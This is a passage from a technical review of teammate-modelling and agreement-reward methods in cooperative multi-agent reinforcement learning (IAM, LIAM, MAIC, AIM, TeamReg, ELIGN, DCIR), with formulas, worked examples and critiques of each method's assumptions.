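$$Q_i(\tau_i, a_i) = \mathbb{E}[y \mid \tau_i, a_i] \;-\; \frac{n-1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}[y \mid \tau_i] \;+\; w_i(\tau_i)$$

$y$ is the team's training target, which is the reward plus the discounted team value at the next step, and $n$ is the number of agents. The first term averages the target over teammates' actions in the stored data when agent $i$ took action $a_i$. The second term is a baseline that also averages over agent $i$'s actions. The last term, $w_i$, depends only on the agent's history, so neither it nor the baseline affects which action ranks highest.

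In the game with two enemies, suppose agent 1 attacks each enemy equally often and agent 2 attacks enemy 1 in 60% of the stored data. The average reward is 1.6 when agent 1 attacks enemy 1, 1.4 when it attacks enemy 2, and 1.5 overall. If we ignore $w_1$, subtracting half of 1.5 gives agent 1 Q-values of 0.85 and 0.65. If agent 2 instead attacks enemy 1 in 90% of the data, the Q-values become 1.15 and 0.35. Agent 1's Q-values therefore contain information about its teammate's habits.

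However, this information is an average over past behaviour, so it may not predict what a particular teammate is about to do. The derivation also applies only to VDN, as Zhang and colleagues point out. In QMIX, the mixing network can double the weight on an agent's Q-values while the values themselves halve, so no such formula determines what they contain. The evidence for using the same targets with QMIX is experimental.

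### Self-other modelling and machine theory of mind

Using an agent's own network as a stand-in for another agent's predates IAM. Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018) called their version self-other modelling (SOM) in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Each of their agents sees the whole environment but not the other's goal.

An agent's policy network takes the state, the agent's own goal and its estimate of the other agent's goal. To improve that estimate, the agent swaps the two roles in the input, so that the network outputs what the agent would do in the other's position. It then adjusts the estimated goal to make the other's observed action more probable, while keeping the network's weights fixed. The agents usually made ten such adjustments per step.

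One test was a game with coins of three colours, in which each of two agents receives a colour as its goal. The shared reward is the square of the number of coins collected in each agent's colour, added together, minus the square of the number collected in the third colour. An agent that knows only its own colour cannot tell which of the other two will help the team. SOM agents learned to favour the partner's colour over the harmful one. Across the study's three games, they correctly inferred the other agent's goal in roughly 60–80% of episodes.

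Two rival methods predicted the other agent's actions instead of its goal. Their predictions were right about half the time, but their agents still picked up as many harmful coins as coins in the partner's colour, so a fairly accurate action prediction can leave out information the agent needs.

Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, studied how an observer can learn to model agents it has not encountered before. In their system, ToMnet, a character network summarises an agent's past episodes, a mental-state network summarises the current episode so far, and a prediction network uses both summaries to predict the agent's behaviour. The observer sees the full state and all the agent's actions, but it is not a teammate and does not act on its predictions.

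ToMnet learns during training how much to infer from a few observations. In one experiment, each agent chose among five moves with its own fixed probabilities. In the most predictable population, each agent nearly always repeated the same move, so after one observed move, the correct probability that the agent would repeat it was about 96%. In the most random population, it was 25%, compared with 20% for a blind guess. ToMnet learned to approximate these probabilities.

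### LIAM

SOM and ToMnet need access to the other agent's situation and actions. LIAM, introduced by Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht (2021) in *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, uses the other agents' observations and actions only during training. After training, the agent needs only its own history.

LIAM has two parts. A recurrent encoder turns the agent's observations up to the present and its past actions into a summary code $z_t$. A decoder then tries to reconstruct the teammate's current observation $o^j_t$ and action $a^j_t$ from that code. Both learn by minimising

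$$L = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\Bigl[\bigl\|\hat{o}^{\,j}(z_t) - o^j_t\bigr\|^2 - \log \hat{\pi}^{\,j}(a^j_t \mid z_t)\Bigr]$$

where $H$ is the length of the episode, $\hat{o}^{\,j}$ is the reconstructed observation and $\hat{\pi}^{\,j}$ gives the predicted action probabilities. To make the loss small, the encoder has to extract whatever the agent's own history reveals about the teammate.

The agent's policy and value function take $z_t$ and the current observation as inputs. They learn from the task reward at the same time as the encoder and decoder learn from the reconstruction loss, but the reward's gradients do not change the encoder. After training, the agent still uses the encoder but not the decoder.

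In the experiments, one agent learns while one of ten fixed policies controls the other agents in each episode. The learning agent is never told which one. In one task, two agents each have to reach the landmark that matches their colour, but each can see only the other's colour. They can send messages, though the learning agent has to find out how its current partner interprets them. The other two tasks are a foraging game and a chase in which the learning agent plays the prey.

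Papoudakis and colleagues compared LIAM with an ordinary recurrent policy and with an ideal version of LIAM whose encoder still reads the other agent's real observations and actions after training. In all three tasks, LIAM's returns were closer to the ideal version's than to the recurrent policy's. In the colour task, after ten steps, LIAM predicted both the partner's action and its own hidden colour with over 90% accuracy. Its action predictions were less accurate in the foraging and chase games, where the other agents are often out of sight.

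In one episode, the learning agent was red but at first inferred that it was blue and set off towards the blue landmark. After it sent several more messages and observed its partner's reactions, its inferred colour changed to red and it turned round.

In the colour task, LIAM's returns fell when its decoder reconstructed only the partner's observations or only the partner's actions. They were lowest when the decoder instead reconstructed the agent's own next observation and action, so the benefit depended on learning from the partner's data. The recurrent policy without a partner model had the same information while acting but earned lower returns, because training on the task reward alone did not make it use that information as well.

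LIAM can work only if the other agent's behaviour affects what the learning agent observes. If it does not, the code will represent an average over everything the other agent might be doing. The decoder's output also grows with every agent added. The other agents never learn, so the experiments do not show whether LIAM would work in a team that trains together.

### MAIC

In *Multi-Agent Incentive Communication via Decentralized Teammate Modeling*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2022) train the whole team at once and use teammate models to generate messages. In their system, MAIC, agent $i$ feeds its own history $\tau_i$ and teammate $j$'s ID $d_j$ into an encoder. The encoder outputs the mean and variance of a normal distribution, from which the agent draws a code $z_{ij}$.

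To connect the code with the teammate's behaviour, MAIC trains a second network that also receives the action $a_j$ that the teammate took. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$L_{m} = D_{KL}\bigl(p(z_{ij} \mid \tau_i, d_j)\;\|\;q(z_{ij} \mid \tau_i, a_j, d_j)\bigr)$$

The loss pulls the code that the agent forms in advance towards the one that the second network forms when given the teammate's action. This does not guarantee an informative code, because the loss can also be zero when neither code carries information about that action. MAIC has no separate action-prediction loss to prevent this, although the error in the team's Q-value also trains the encoder.

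The agent uses the code to compute a message $m_{ij}$ with one number for each of the teammate's actions. The teammate adds all the messages it receives to its own Q-values:

$$Q_j(\tau_j, \cdot) = Q^{loc}_j(\tau_j, \cdot) + \sum_{i \neq j} m_{ij}$$

In the game with two enemies, if agent 2 values both attacks at 1.5, a message of (0.1, −0.1) is enough to make it attack enemy 1.

Without the teammate models, MAIC did about as well as plain QMIX on two StarCraft maps, so the models were important for making messages useful. In a foraging test with four agents, the agents' codes for a teammate they rarely saw varied much more than their other codes, as expected if they had little information about that teammate.

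MAIC's successes are weaker evidence for models that work without communication. In one of its tests, three agents start at random points in separate corridors, see only their own positions and have to reach the goal at the same moment. MAIC solved this task, while QMIX almost always failed. At the start, no model could infer a teammate's position from an agent's own history, so the messages must have supplied it.

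### AIM

Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) introduced AIM in *Think How Your Teammates Think*. It builds on QMIX and models teammates without exchanging messages. All the agents learn together. The researchers argue that training with fixed teammates, as LIAM does, limits how well a team can learn to cooperate. Their model follows a teammate's decision through perception, belief and action.

In the perception stage, agent $i$ builds an imagined observation for teammate $j$ by re-centring its own view on $j$ and keeping only the part that both can see. A recurrent network combines these observations over time into an estimated history $\hat{h}_{ij}$, so AIM retains some of the teammate's past that a single imagined observation would leave out.

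The belief stage produces a summary code $z_{ij}$ from agent $i$'s own history and the teammate's identity number. It uses the same kind of divergence loss as MAIC, $L_{mi}$, and adds a loss that keeps the code stable from one step to the next:

$$L_{cn} = -\frac{z^{\,t-1}_{ij} \cdot z^{\,t}_{ij}}{\|z^{\,t-1}_{ij}\|\,\|z^{\,t}_{ij}\|}$$

This is the negative cosine similarity of two successive codes, and it is lowest when they point in the same direction.

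The action stage combines the estimated history and the code to predict the teammate's action. Its cross-entropy loss, $L_{ce}$, compares the prediction with the real action and also trains the earlier stages. Without this loss, a constant code that carries no information about the teammate could minimise both $L_{mi}$ and $L_{cn}$. The full modelling loss is a weighted sum of all three losses.

Wu and colleagues tested a version of AIM that also forms its belief code from the imagined view, instead of from the agent's own history. Using the agent's own history was better on all four StarCraft maps in the comparison, by 5 to 14 percentage points. Re-centring discards information about the agent's surroundings that may help to predict the teammate, and the results suggest that the imagined view should supplement the agent's own history rather than replace it.

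Because some predictions will be poor, AIM selects which teammates' codes to use. A small network gives each estimated history an accuracy score $c_{ij}$, and the scores for all pairs of agents form a matrix $C$. Two losses train the scores:

$$L_{sy} = \|C - C^{\top}\|_F, \qquad L_{se} = -\sum_i c_{ii}$$

The symmetry loss $L_{sy}$ trains two agents to give each other similar scores, since both views come from the same overlap. The self-evaluation loss $L_{se}$ trains each agent to give its own history a high score, because that history is real. Wu and colleagues expect estimated histories that resemble real ones to receive high scores too, since neural networks tend to give similar outputs for similar inputs.

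Neither loss measures accuracy directly. A matrix with high scores on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else would minimise both without ranking any teammate above another. Removing the whole selection stage made AIM worse, which shows that the stage is useful, but not that its scores identify the most accurate predictions.

Each agent keeps the $k$ teammates with the highest scores. An attention mechanism then sums their codes, giving more weight to teammates whose estimated histories are more relevant to the agent's own. The agent computes its Q-values from this sum and its own history. Raising $k$ improved performance at first, then worsened it as less useful teammates were included. AIM uses the same $k$ throughout a task, which Wu and colleagues call a limitation.

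### Using the prediction

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Social Motivation for Modelling Other Agents under Partial Observability in Decentralised Training*, distinguish several uses for a model of other agents. The agent can take the prediction or code as an extra input when it acts. The prediction task can share layers with the policy network and so improve the features that the policy uses. Or the training algorithm can turn the prediction into a reward. The systems above differ in this as well as in what they predict:

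| Method | Information used by the model | Training target | Use | Do the modelled agents also learn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOM | Full state and the other's actions | The other's actions, to infer its goal | Policy input | Yes |
| ToMnet | Full state and past behaviour | Future behaviour | Prediction only | No |
| LIAM | Own history | Teammate's observation and action | Policy input | No |
| MAIC | Own history and teammate's number | Code linked to teammate's action | Messages | Yes |
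| AIM | Own history and imagined views | Teammate's action | Input to Q-values | Yes |
| IAM | Own observation in training, imagined views for the reward | Own Q-values | Intrinsic reward | Yes |

Feeding the prediction to the policy is the main alternative to rewarding agreement. It leaves the task's reward unchanged, so agents gain nothing by behaving predictably unless this also helps the team. If the prediction is useless, the policy can learn to ignore it, although the extra input may slow learning. However, the agent needs the prediction model whenever it acts, and a wrong prediction can lead directly to a wrong action. An agreement reward needs the model only during training, but errors in the model can change what the agents learn to do.

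An ordinary recurrent network might also learn to model its partner without a dedicated component. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*. They trained agents in the cooking game Overcooked with partners that were fast at some jobs and slow at others. Each agent could assign jobs to its partner and received only the task reward.

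Afterwards, the researchers trained simple linear models to predict the partner's speed at each job from the agent's memory. At the start of an episode, these models did no better than models trained on random data. Their accuracy rose as the agent watched its partner, and was much higher for agents that could assign jobs than for agents that could not. The recurrent network therefore learned to represent the partner when this helped the agent earn more reward.

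The experiment did not include a dedicated teammate model, so it does not contradict LIAM's advantage over a recurrent policy. But it makes the recurrent policy an essential comparison, because without it researchers might credit the teammate model with something the agent's memory already does.

### When everyone is learning

When a whole team trains together, each agent's behaviour changes while its teammates are learning to predict it. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Progress on Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Environment*, count this simultaneous change among the main challenges of the field. A teammate model's older training data may no longer match how the teammate acts.

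Suppose a teammate attacked enemy 1 nine times in ten in the older half of the replay buffer but once in ten in the newer half. A model trained on the whole buffer will predict a 50% chance of that attack, although the current rate is 10%. If agents act on their predictions, the problem can also reinforce itself, because a change in one agent's model changes its behaviour and makes its teammates' models of it outdated.

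MAIC is vulnerable to this problem because its teammate models learn from stored actions. IAM partly avoids it because its targets are the outputs of the agent's current Q-network on stored observations. But the targets still change whenever the Q-network does, and the stored observations come from older policies.

Researchers can give more weight to recent episodes or let the model learn faster than the policy. LIAM uses the second approach, though its teammates are fixed. In *Dreaming of Others*, Leroy-Stone (2026) proposes a world model that represents the teammate and the rest of the environment in separate parts of its internal state, so that a change in the teammate's behaviour would look less like a change in the environment. A world model is a network that predicts what will happen next so that an agent can practise on imagined episodes. The paper contains no experiments.

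### Checking the predictions

A model's accuracy means little without knowing how easy the prediction was. If a teammate takes the same action in 70% of steps, always guessing that action is 70% accurate, so a model with 72% accuracy has learned very little. With model accuracy $A$ and constant-guess accuracy $B$, a more useful measure is

$$\frac{A - B}{1 - B}$$

This is the share of the constant guess's errors that the model eliminates, here $0.02/0.30$, or about 7%. For a model that outputs probabilities, the corresponding baseline is the cross-entropy loss from always predicting the teammate's overall action frequencies.

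Even this can be too lenient, because many actions continue for several steps. A football player running to the right will probably still be running to the right a moment later. The model should therefore also do better than repeating the teammate's last visible action, particularly at the steps where the teammate changes action, since a prediction would often be most useful then.

The researchers should run these comparisons on new episodes with the current policies, and report results separately for teammates in and out of sight. They should also check whether better predictions lead to better play, since action predictions that were right about half the time did not help the agents in Raileanu and colleagues' coin game.

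IAM needs a different test because its action model outputs Q-values. During training, the simulator can provide a teammate's real observation and Q-values. Researchers could subtract the average from each set of Q-values, compare the teammate's real values with the model's output for the imagined view, and measure how quickly the match worsens as the agents move apart. This would directly test whether the model's output contains information about the teammate. Zhang and colleagues evaluate the model only by team performance.

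### Rewarding agents for staying in view

LIAM, MAIC and AIM get their data about teammates from the training algorithm, which can access every agent's records. Nguyen and colleagues study the harder case in which an agent has only its own observations, even during training, and so can learn about others only while it can see them.

They identify two ways this can go wrong. An agent trained to predict its surroundings can keep its errors low by going somewhere empty, where nothing changes. It can also learn the parts of the task that need no cooperation and never learn much about its partner. In their experiment, adding a teammate model did not by itself make agents meet more often.

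Their solution is an intrinsic reward for keeping others in view. The algorithm counts the number of steps $c$ in a recent window during which the agent could see another agent, and adds

$$r^{sm} = \alpha\, e^{K_s c}, \qquad \alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(\tanh(-K_w \Delta_w) + 1\bigr) - K_m \log p(a^j \mid \tau_i)$$

to the task reward. The weight $\alpha$ rises when the agent's results get worse or when it predicts its partner's actions badly. $\Delta_w$ is the change in the lowest return between one group of episodes and the next, and the three $K$ values are constants. With $K_w = 15$, as in the experiments, the part of $\alpha$ that depends on results is 0.5 if nothing changes. It rises to 0.95 if the lowest return falls by 0.1, and drops to 0.05 if it rises by 0.1.

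Anyone implementing the formula should check the scale of the count $c$. The paper describes the reward as proportional to the time in view, but the formula is exponential. With the reported $K_s = 5$, a raw count of one gives $e^5$, about 148, and a count of two gives about 22,000. The original code therefore probably rescales the count.

The method was tested in a version of the colour task in which agents could see only nearby partners. The reward reduced the action-prediction loss from 1.22 to 0.86. Assuming natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the partner's real action rose from about 29% to 42%. The team's average return improved from −17.4 to −16.6, mostly because the learning agent sent messages that its partner could follow. The reward made almost no difference for agents without a teammate model, so the benefit came from better modelling and not simply from staying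 close.

The learning agent's partners were again fixed policies, and meeting them did not conflict much with the task. The same reward could pull teammates out of position in tasks where they need to spread out, such as covering distant landmarks or giving a footballer space to receive a pass.

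## Rewarding agreement with teammates' expectations

Once a training algorithm has a model of an agent's teammates, it can measure how far the agent departs from what the model predicts and penalise the difference. TeamReg measures this departure by comparing an agent's policy with a teammate's prediction of it, ELIGN by comparing the agent's next observation with a predicted one, and IAM by comparing two lists of Q-values. The same behaviour can score well under one method and badly under another, and the formulas do not always match their descriptions.

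### TeamReg

*Promoting Coordination through Policy Regularization in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Barde and colleagues, 2020) starts from a small game in which two agents act as the wheels of a vehicle. Each agent chooses left or right, and the vehicle moves only if both choose the same direction. The agents lose 1 point per step until the vehicle reaches the end of a track. In a second version of the game, agent 2 instead chooses "agree" or "disagree", and a built-in rule converts this into the same direction as agent 1 or the opposite one.

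Q-learning agents learned the second version much faster. Roy and colleagues explain that "disagree" now leaves the vehicle where it is whatever agent 1 does, so agent 2's Q-values are less noisy. However, the built-in rule lets agent 2 copy a choice that agent 1 is making at that moment, which separate agents cannot do. The game shows that coordinated exploration is valuable, but not that agents can achieve it using only their own observations.

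TeamReg tries to teach agents a softer form of this coordination. It extends MADDPG, a CTDE method in which each agent has its own policy, and a value function with access to everyone's observations and actions guides the training. Agent $i$'s policy network gains an extra output for each teammate $j$, which predicts $j$'s action from $i$'s own observation. When actions are discrete, the score for this prediction is

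$$J^{i,j}_{TS} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[D_{KL}\bigl(\pi_j(\cdot \mid o_j)\;\|\;\hat{\pi}_{ij}(\cdot \mid o_i)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

where $\pi_j$ is the teammate's real policy and $\hat{\pi}_{ij}$ is agent $i$'s prediction of it. For continuous actions, the mean squared error between the predicted and real actions replaces the divergence. The score is 0 for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise. Agent $i$ is then trained to maximise

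$$J_i = J^{PG}_i + \lambda_1 \sum_{j \ne i} J^{i,j}_{TS} + \lambda_2 \sum_{j \ne i} J^{j,i}_{TS}$$

The first term, $J^{PG}_i$, is the expected return from the task. The weight $\lambda_1$ determines how much agent $i$ gains by predicting its teammates well, and $\lambda_2$ determines how much it gains when its teammates predict agent $i$ well.

TeamReg updates the policy directly with the gradient of the score, so an agent does not have to discover by trial and error which behaviour its teammates expect. It adds nothing to the reward at each step, so the score is not strictly an intrinsic reward.

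In the game with two enemies, suppose agent 2 attacks enemy 1 with probability 0.6 and agent 1 predicts 0.8. The divergence is

$$0.6 \ln\frac{0.6}{0.8} + 0.4 \ln\frac{0.4}{0.2} \approx 0.105$$

Training reduces it by moving agent 1's prediction down towards 0.6, through the $\lambda_1$ term, and agent 2's policy up towards 0.8, through the $\lambda_2$ term. If agent 1 had predicted 0.4, the $\lambda_2$ term would have moved agent 2's policy down, whichever enemy was the better target. Only $J^{PG}_i$ reflects how well the team does. Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, warns that extra objectives of this kind can change which policies are best, and can harm performance when they are poorly related to the main goal.

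Under this formula, an agent that attacks each of two enemies half the time scores perfectly if its teammates predict 50% for each, so the discrete version makes an agent's tendencies predictable but not necessarily its actions. The formula also discourages agents from using private information. Suppose agent 1 can see which enemy is nearly dead and always attacks that one, but agent 2 cannot see the enemies' health. If the two enemies are equally likely to be the weak one, agent 2's best prediction is 50% for each, which leaves a divergence of $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. Agent 1 can eliminate this penalty only by ignoring what it knows about the enemies' health.

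Setting $\lambda_2$ to 0 leaves an ordinary teammate model that shares layers with the policy. In a task where three agents had to cover three landmarks, this version averaged a return of 183, compared with 216 for full TeamReg and 159 for plain MADDPG. Full TeamReg also had the lowest prediction errors, so the $\lambda_2$ term made agents more predictable. The errors rose again once the agents began to master the task and the return outweighed the extra terms. Roy and colleagues suggest that predictability may help agents explore in a more structured way before they receive much reward.

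*Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) instead proposes an intrinsic reward for predicting what other agents believe. This encourages an agent to learn about its teammates, but it does not directly reward the teammates for being easier to predict.

### CoachReg

Agents can also coordinate by recognising the same situation and switching to the same plan. Roy and colleagues' second method, CoachReg, trains agents to do this without a signal telling them when to switch.

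Each agent's policy contains several sub-policies. In Roy and colleagues' experiments, the first hidden layer of the policy network has 128 units, and each of four masks leaves a different 32 of them active. Agent $i$ chooses a mask $e$ from its own observation, with probabilities $p_i(e \mid o_i)$. During training, a central network called the coach sees everyone's observations $\mathbf{o}$ and produces its own probabilities $p_c(e \mid \mathbf{o})$. The agreement score is

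$$J^{i}_{E} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[D_{KL}\bigl(p_c(\cdot \mid \mathbf{o})\;\|\;p_i(\cdot \mid o_i)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

and agent $i$ maximises

$$J_i = J^{PG}_i + \lambda_1 J^i_E + \lambda_2 J^i_{EPG}$$

where $J^i_{EPG}$ is the expected return when the agent uses the coach's mask instead of its own. The coach maximises the average of $J^i_{EPG} + \lambda_3 J^i_E$ over all agents. It therefore learns to choose masks that lead to high returns and that the agents can guess from their separate views. After training, the agents choose their masks without the coach.

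A mask has no fixed meaning. The same mask might send one agent left and another right, so agents can agree on a plan while doing different jobs. In one game, two agents joined by a spring had to bounce a ball towards a target. They learned to use different masks for different positions of the ball and target, and both switched to the same mask.

The agents' separate views still limit this agreement. If only agent 1 can see what distinguishes two situations, agent 2 cannot know which mask to use. The $\lambda_3$ term then encourages the coach to use the same mask in both, even if separate plans would work better.

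### ELIGN

The idea behind *ELIGN* (Ma, Wang et al., 2022) comes from zoology. Locusts march together and ants build bridges without a leader. According to the self-organisation principle, such groups stay coordinated because each animal predicts what its near neighbours will do and adjusts to them. The ELIGN reward is likewise designed for agents to compute from local information, without centralised training.

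Each agent learns a dynamics model $f_i$, which predicts its next observation from its current observation and action. Training minimises the squared error between the predicted observation and the real one, $o'_i$. Ideally, agent $i$'s reward would use its teammates' models:

$$r_i = -\frac{1}{|N(i)|} \sum_{j \in N(i)} \bigl\| o'_i - f_j(o_i, a_i) \bigr\|$$

where $N(i)$ contains the agents in sight, including agent $i$ itself. But an agent that trains separately cannot access a teammate's model. Ma and colleagues therefore use its own model in place of the teammate's, and restrict the observation to the part that both agents can see, $o_{i \cap j}$:

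$$r_i = -\frac{1}{|N(i)|} \sum_{j \in N(i)} \bigl\| o'_{i \cap j} - f_i(o_{i \cap j}, a_i) \bigr\|$$

They add this to the team reward with a weight of 1 divided by the number of entries in the observation.

Ma and colleagues describe the method as rewarding agents for acting as their neighbours expect. In their illustration, agent $i$ is close to a goal and teammate $j$ expects it to move up towards the goal, so moving up earns a higher reward than moving down. However, the formula does not directly produce this result, because the model receives the action $a_i$ as an input. If the agent moves down, the model predicts the result of moving down, perhaps just as accurately. The reward therefore penalises outcomes that are hard to predict even when the action is known.

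Suppose two agents at positions 0 and 3 on a line can observe both positions. Agent 1 moves one step left or right at random, while agent 2 always moves one step right. A well-trained model predicts positions of −1 and 4 if agent 1 moves left, and 1 and 4 if it moves right. Both predictions are exact, so agent 1 receives the highest possible reward of 0, even though nobody could guess its moves correctly more than half the time.

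If the agents swap habits, agent 1 always moves right and agent 2 moves at random. The prediction with the lowest average squared error then puts agent 2 at 3, but it will be at 2 or 4. The error is 1 at every step, so agent 1's reward is −1 even though its own behaviour is perfectly predictable.

An agent can still get more reward by moving where events are easier to predict, for instance near teammates with regular habits. It may also get more reward by repeating familiar actions, because a model is usually less accurate for actions it has rarely seen in a given situation. This second effect is closer to what Ma and colleagues describe, but it should fade as the model learns the unfamiliar actions. They also found that adding noise to the model's predictions lowered performance, so the method works best where an agent can learn an accurate model.

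For games with opponents, Ma and colleagues reverse the sign:

$$r_i = \frac{1}{|N_{adv}(i)|} \sum_{k \in N_{adv}(i)} \bigl\| o'_{i \cap k} - f_i(o_{i \cap k}, a_i) \bigr\|$$

where $N_{adv}(i)$ is the set of opponents in sight. They intend this to make agents unpredictable to their opponents. But the prediction still comes from agent $i$'s own model, which knows the action. A footballer who feints left and runs right therefore gains nothing from the feint itself if the model can predict what follows. The reward would be higher near an opponent who moves erratically, whether or not the agent has done anything to surprise that opponent.

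### IAM's reward in numbers

IAM compares tendencies instead of outcomes. For each visible teammate $j$, it applies the action model $F_i$, a learned copy of the agent's own Q-function, to the imagined observation $o_{i \to j}$. The reward is

$$r^{AM}_i = -\frac{1}{|S(i)|} \sum_{j \in S(i)} \bigl\| F_i(o_{i \to j}, \cdot) - Q_i(o_i, \cdot) \bigr\|_2$$

where $S(i)$ is the set of visible teammates. The formula is undefined if no teammate is visible, so anyone implementing it has to choose a value for that case. Zero is a natural choice, but it is also the highest reward an agent can receive.

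Suppose agent 1 has three actions with Q-values of (4, 1, 0), and the modelled expectations are (3.5, 1.5, 0) for agent 2 and (1, 4, 0) for agent 3. Agent 2's list favours the same action slightly less strongly, while agent 3's favours a different one. The distances are

$$\sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.5^2 + 0^2} \approx 0.71 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sqrt{3^2 + 3^2 + 0^2} \approx 4.24$$

and the reward is minus their average, about −2.47.

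The reward therefore penalizes serious disagreement more than mild disagreement, but it also changes for reasons unrelated to preferences. Doubling every Q-value doubles the penalty. Adding 2 to each of agent 1's own Q-values raises the first distance from 0.71 to 3.54, even though agent 1 still prefers the same actions by the same margins.

One alternative is to convert the lists into probabilities before comparing them. The softmax function does this by giving action $a$ a probability proportional to $e^{Q(a)}$. It converts agent 1's Q-values into probabilities of about (0.936, 0.047, 0.017) and the expectation for agent 2 into about (0.858, 0.116, 0.026). The table compares IAM's distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between these probabilities.

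| | Q-value distance, agent 2 | Q-value distance, agent 3 | IAM reward | Divergence, agent 2 | Divergence, agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 0.71 | 4.24 | −2.47 | 0.03 | 2.67 |
| All values doubled | 1.41 | 8.49 | −4.95 | 0.01 | 5.97 |
| 2 added to agent 1's own values | 3.54 | 5.48 | −4.51 | 0.03 | 2.67 |

Adding a constant to all of an agent's Q-values does not change the probabilities, but doubling the Q-values makes the agent's preference more extreme. This brings the probabilities of agents that favour the same action closer together and pushes those of agents that disagree further apart. Researchers can reduce this effect by dividing the Q-values by their typical spread before converting them to probabilities.

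The added constant is a practical problem as well as a mathematical one. IAM's squared distance is the sum of two parts. One measures differences in preference, and the other is the number of actions multiplied by the squared difference between the two lists' averages. In the last row of the table, preferences contribute 0.5 to agent 2's squared distance of 12.5, and the averages contribute the other 12.

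If all of an agent's Q-values shifted equally in every situation, the action model would soon learn the shift and the penalty would disappear. But the averages can also differ because the real and imagined views differ. For example, an agent might see two enemies when only one is within its teammate's range, so the imagined view contains only that one. The battle may then look easier and all the Q-values may be higher, even if both views favour the same attack. Here too, subtracting each list's average first fixes the problem.

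### Deciding when to agree

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *DCIR*, base their reward on action probabilities. They show two agents the same observation and measure how differently they would act:

$$C_{ij} = D_{KL}\bigl(\pi_j(\cdot \mid o_i)\;\|\;\pi_i(\cdot \mid o_i)\bigr)$$

DCIR compares two agents' policies on one observation, whereas IAM compares one agent's preferences across two observations. Shared network weights are therefore a problem for DCIR. If both agents use the same network and nothing in the input identifies them, their probabilities are identical and $C_{ij}$ is always 0.

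Lin and colleagues also question whether agreement is always desirable. If two agents see the same goal and only one is needed there, the other should keep exploring. Their reward therefore multiplies each difference by a learned factor:

$$r_i = \sum_{j \ne i} \alpha_{ij}\, C_{ij}$$

A negative $\alpha_{ij}$ rewards agent $i$ for acting like agent $j$, and a positive one rewards it for acting differently. A separate network computes these factors from all the agents' observations. It learns from the team reward alone, by estimating how changing the factors would alter the agents' policies and, in turn, the return.

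In a pilot study, Lin and colleagues tested whether trained agents behaved alike or differently as the situation required. Earlier methods such as ELIGN succeeded 75% of the time when agents had to behave alike and 69% when they had to differ. DCIR raised these figures to 88% and 97%. IAM has no equivalent of $\alpha_{ij}$, so it always penalises a difference between the two lists.

### How IAM's reward affects behaviour

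Zhang and colleagues write that their reward encourages agents to "align their actions with their neighbors' predictions". But the formula does not include the agent's action. The reward depends on the agent's observation and the current networks, so at any given step it is the same whichever action the agent takes.

In the one-step game with two enemies, IAM would add the same penalty to every cell of the table, so the agents would still have no reason to prefer one target over the other. Yet Zhang and colleagues use a very similar situation, with two agents and two enemies, to explain the problem that IAM is meant to solve.

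In a longer task, the reward can influence which situations an agent tries to reach. Suppose moving left leads to an observation where the intrinsic reward is −0.71, and moving right leads to one where it is −2.47. With an intrinsic weight $\beta$ of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the value of moving left is about 0.17 higher if everything else is equal, so the agent learns to move left. The penalty at the current step is the same for both moves, so it doesn't affect the choice.

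IAM's intrinsic reward is part of the error term in the loss. Zhang and colleagues treat that term as a constant when they compute gradients, so IAM does not pull the Q-values directly towards the modelled expectations either. TeamReg, by contrast, adjusts an agent's policy directly to bring it closer to its teammates' predictions.

IAM favours situations where the agent's preferences would change little if it stood where its teammates stand. Often, these are situations where the agent is close to its teammates. If two agents are almost at the same point and see the same units, the imagined view is nearly identical to the real one, and a well-trained action model returns nearly the same Q-values. Being close together could help agents concentrate their fire, because more of them would have the same enemies in range. But the reward would then encourage agents to share a position, and only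 indirectly to agree on a target.

### Whose expectation IAM measures

The meaning of IAM's modelled expectation depends on whether the agents share network weights. If they all use one Q-network, the action model's output for the imagined view approximates that network's output for the teammate's real view. It therefore estimates the teammate's own tendency, with errors from whatever the imagined view leaves out. If the network also takes an agent's number as input, the imagined observation should include the teammate's number.

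If each agent has its own network, the output describes what agent $i$ would prefer in the teammate's place, which may be quite different from what the teammate has learned to prefer. Zhang and colleagues' equations give each agent separate parameters, and their main theorem assumes that these parameters differ.

In neither case is the output a teammate's prediction of agent $i$. To compute such a prediction, the algorithm would have to start from teammate $j$'s observation, re-centre it on agent $i$, and apply $j$'s action model:

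$$r_i = -\frac{1}{|S(i)|} \sum_{j \in S(i)} \bigl\| F_j(o_{j \to i}, \cdot) - Q_i(o_i, \cdot) \bigr\|_2$$

Centralised training makes this possible.

The two formulas can give very different results. In the earlier case, two agents approach an enemy from opposite sides, with agent 1 on the left. Suppose agent 1's Q-values are 4 for moving right and 1 for moving left. IAM re-centres agent 1's view on agent 2, which has the enemy on its left, so the modelled expectation might be 1 for moving right and 4 for moving left. The distance is then 4.24, even though both agents are acting as they should. The alternative formula re-centres agent 2's view on agent 1 and correctly predicts that agent 1 will move right, so the distance is close to 0.

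But the alternative would be worse at making agents choose the same target, so IAM's published formula may be more useful when the goal is to attack a common enemy. If agent 2 correctly predicts that agent 1 will attack enemy 1, the alternative imposes no penalty, even if agent 2 itself prefers enemy 2. With shared weights, the published formula does penalise this difference. It is therefore better understood as a measure of whether teammates have the same preferences than of whether they can predict one another.

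### Choosing a form of agreement

IAM suits teams of similar agents that should often choose the same numbered action. It fits methods like QMIX because it uses the Q-values they already compute. The task must last several steps because the reward works only through later situations. Zhang and colleagues did not test continuous actions.

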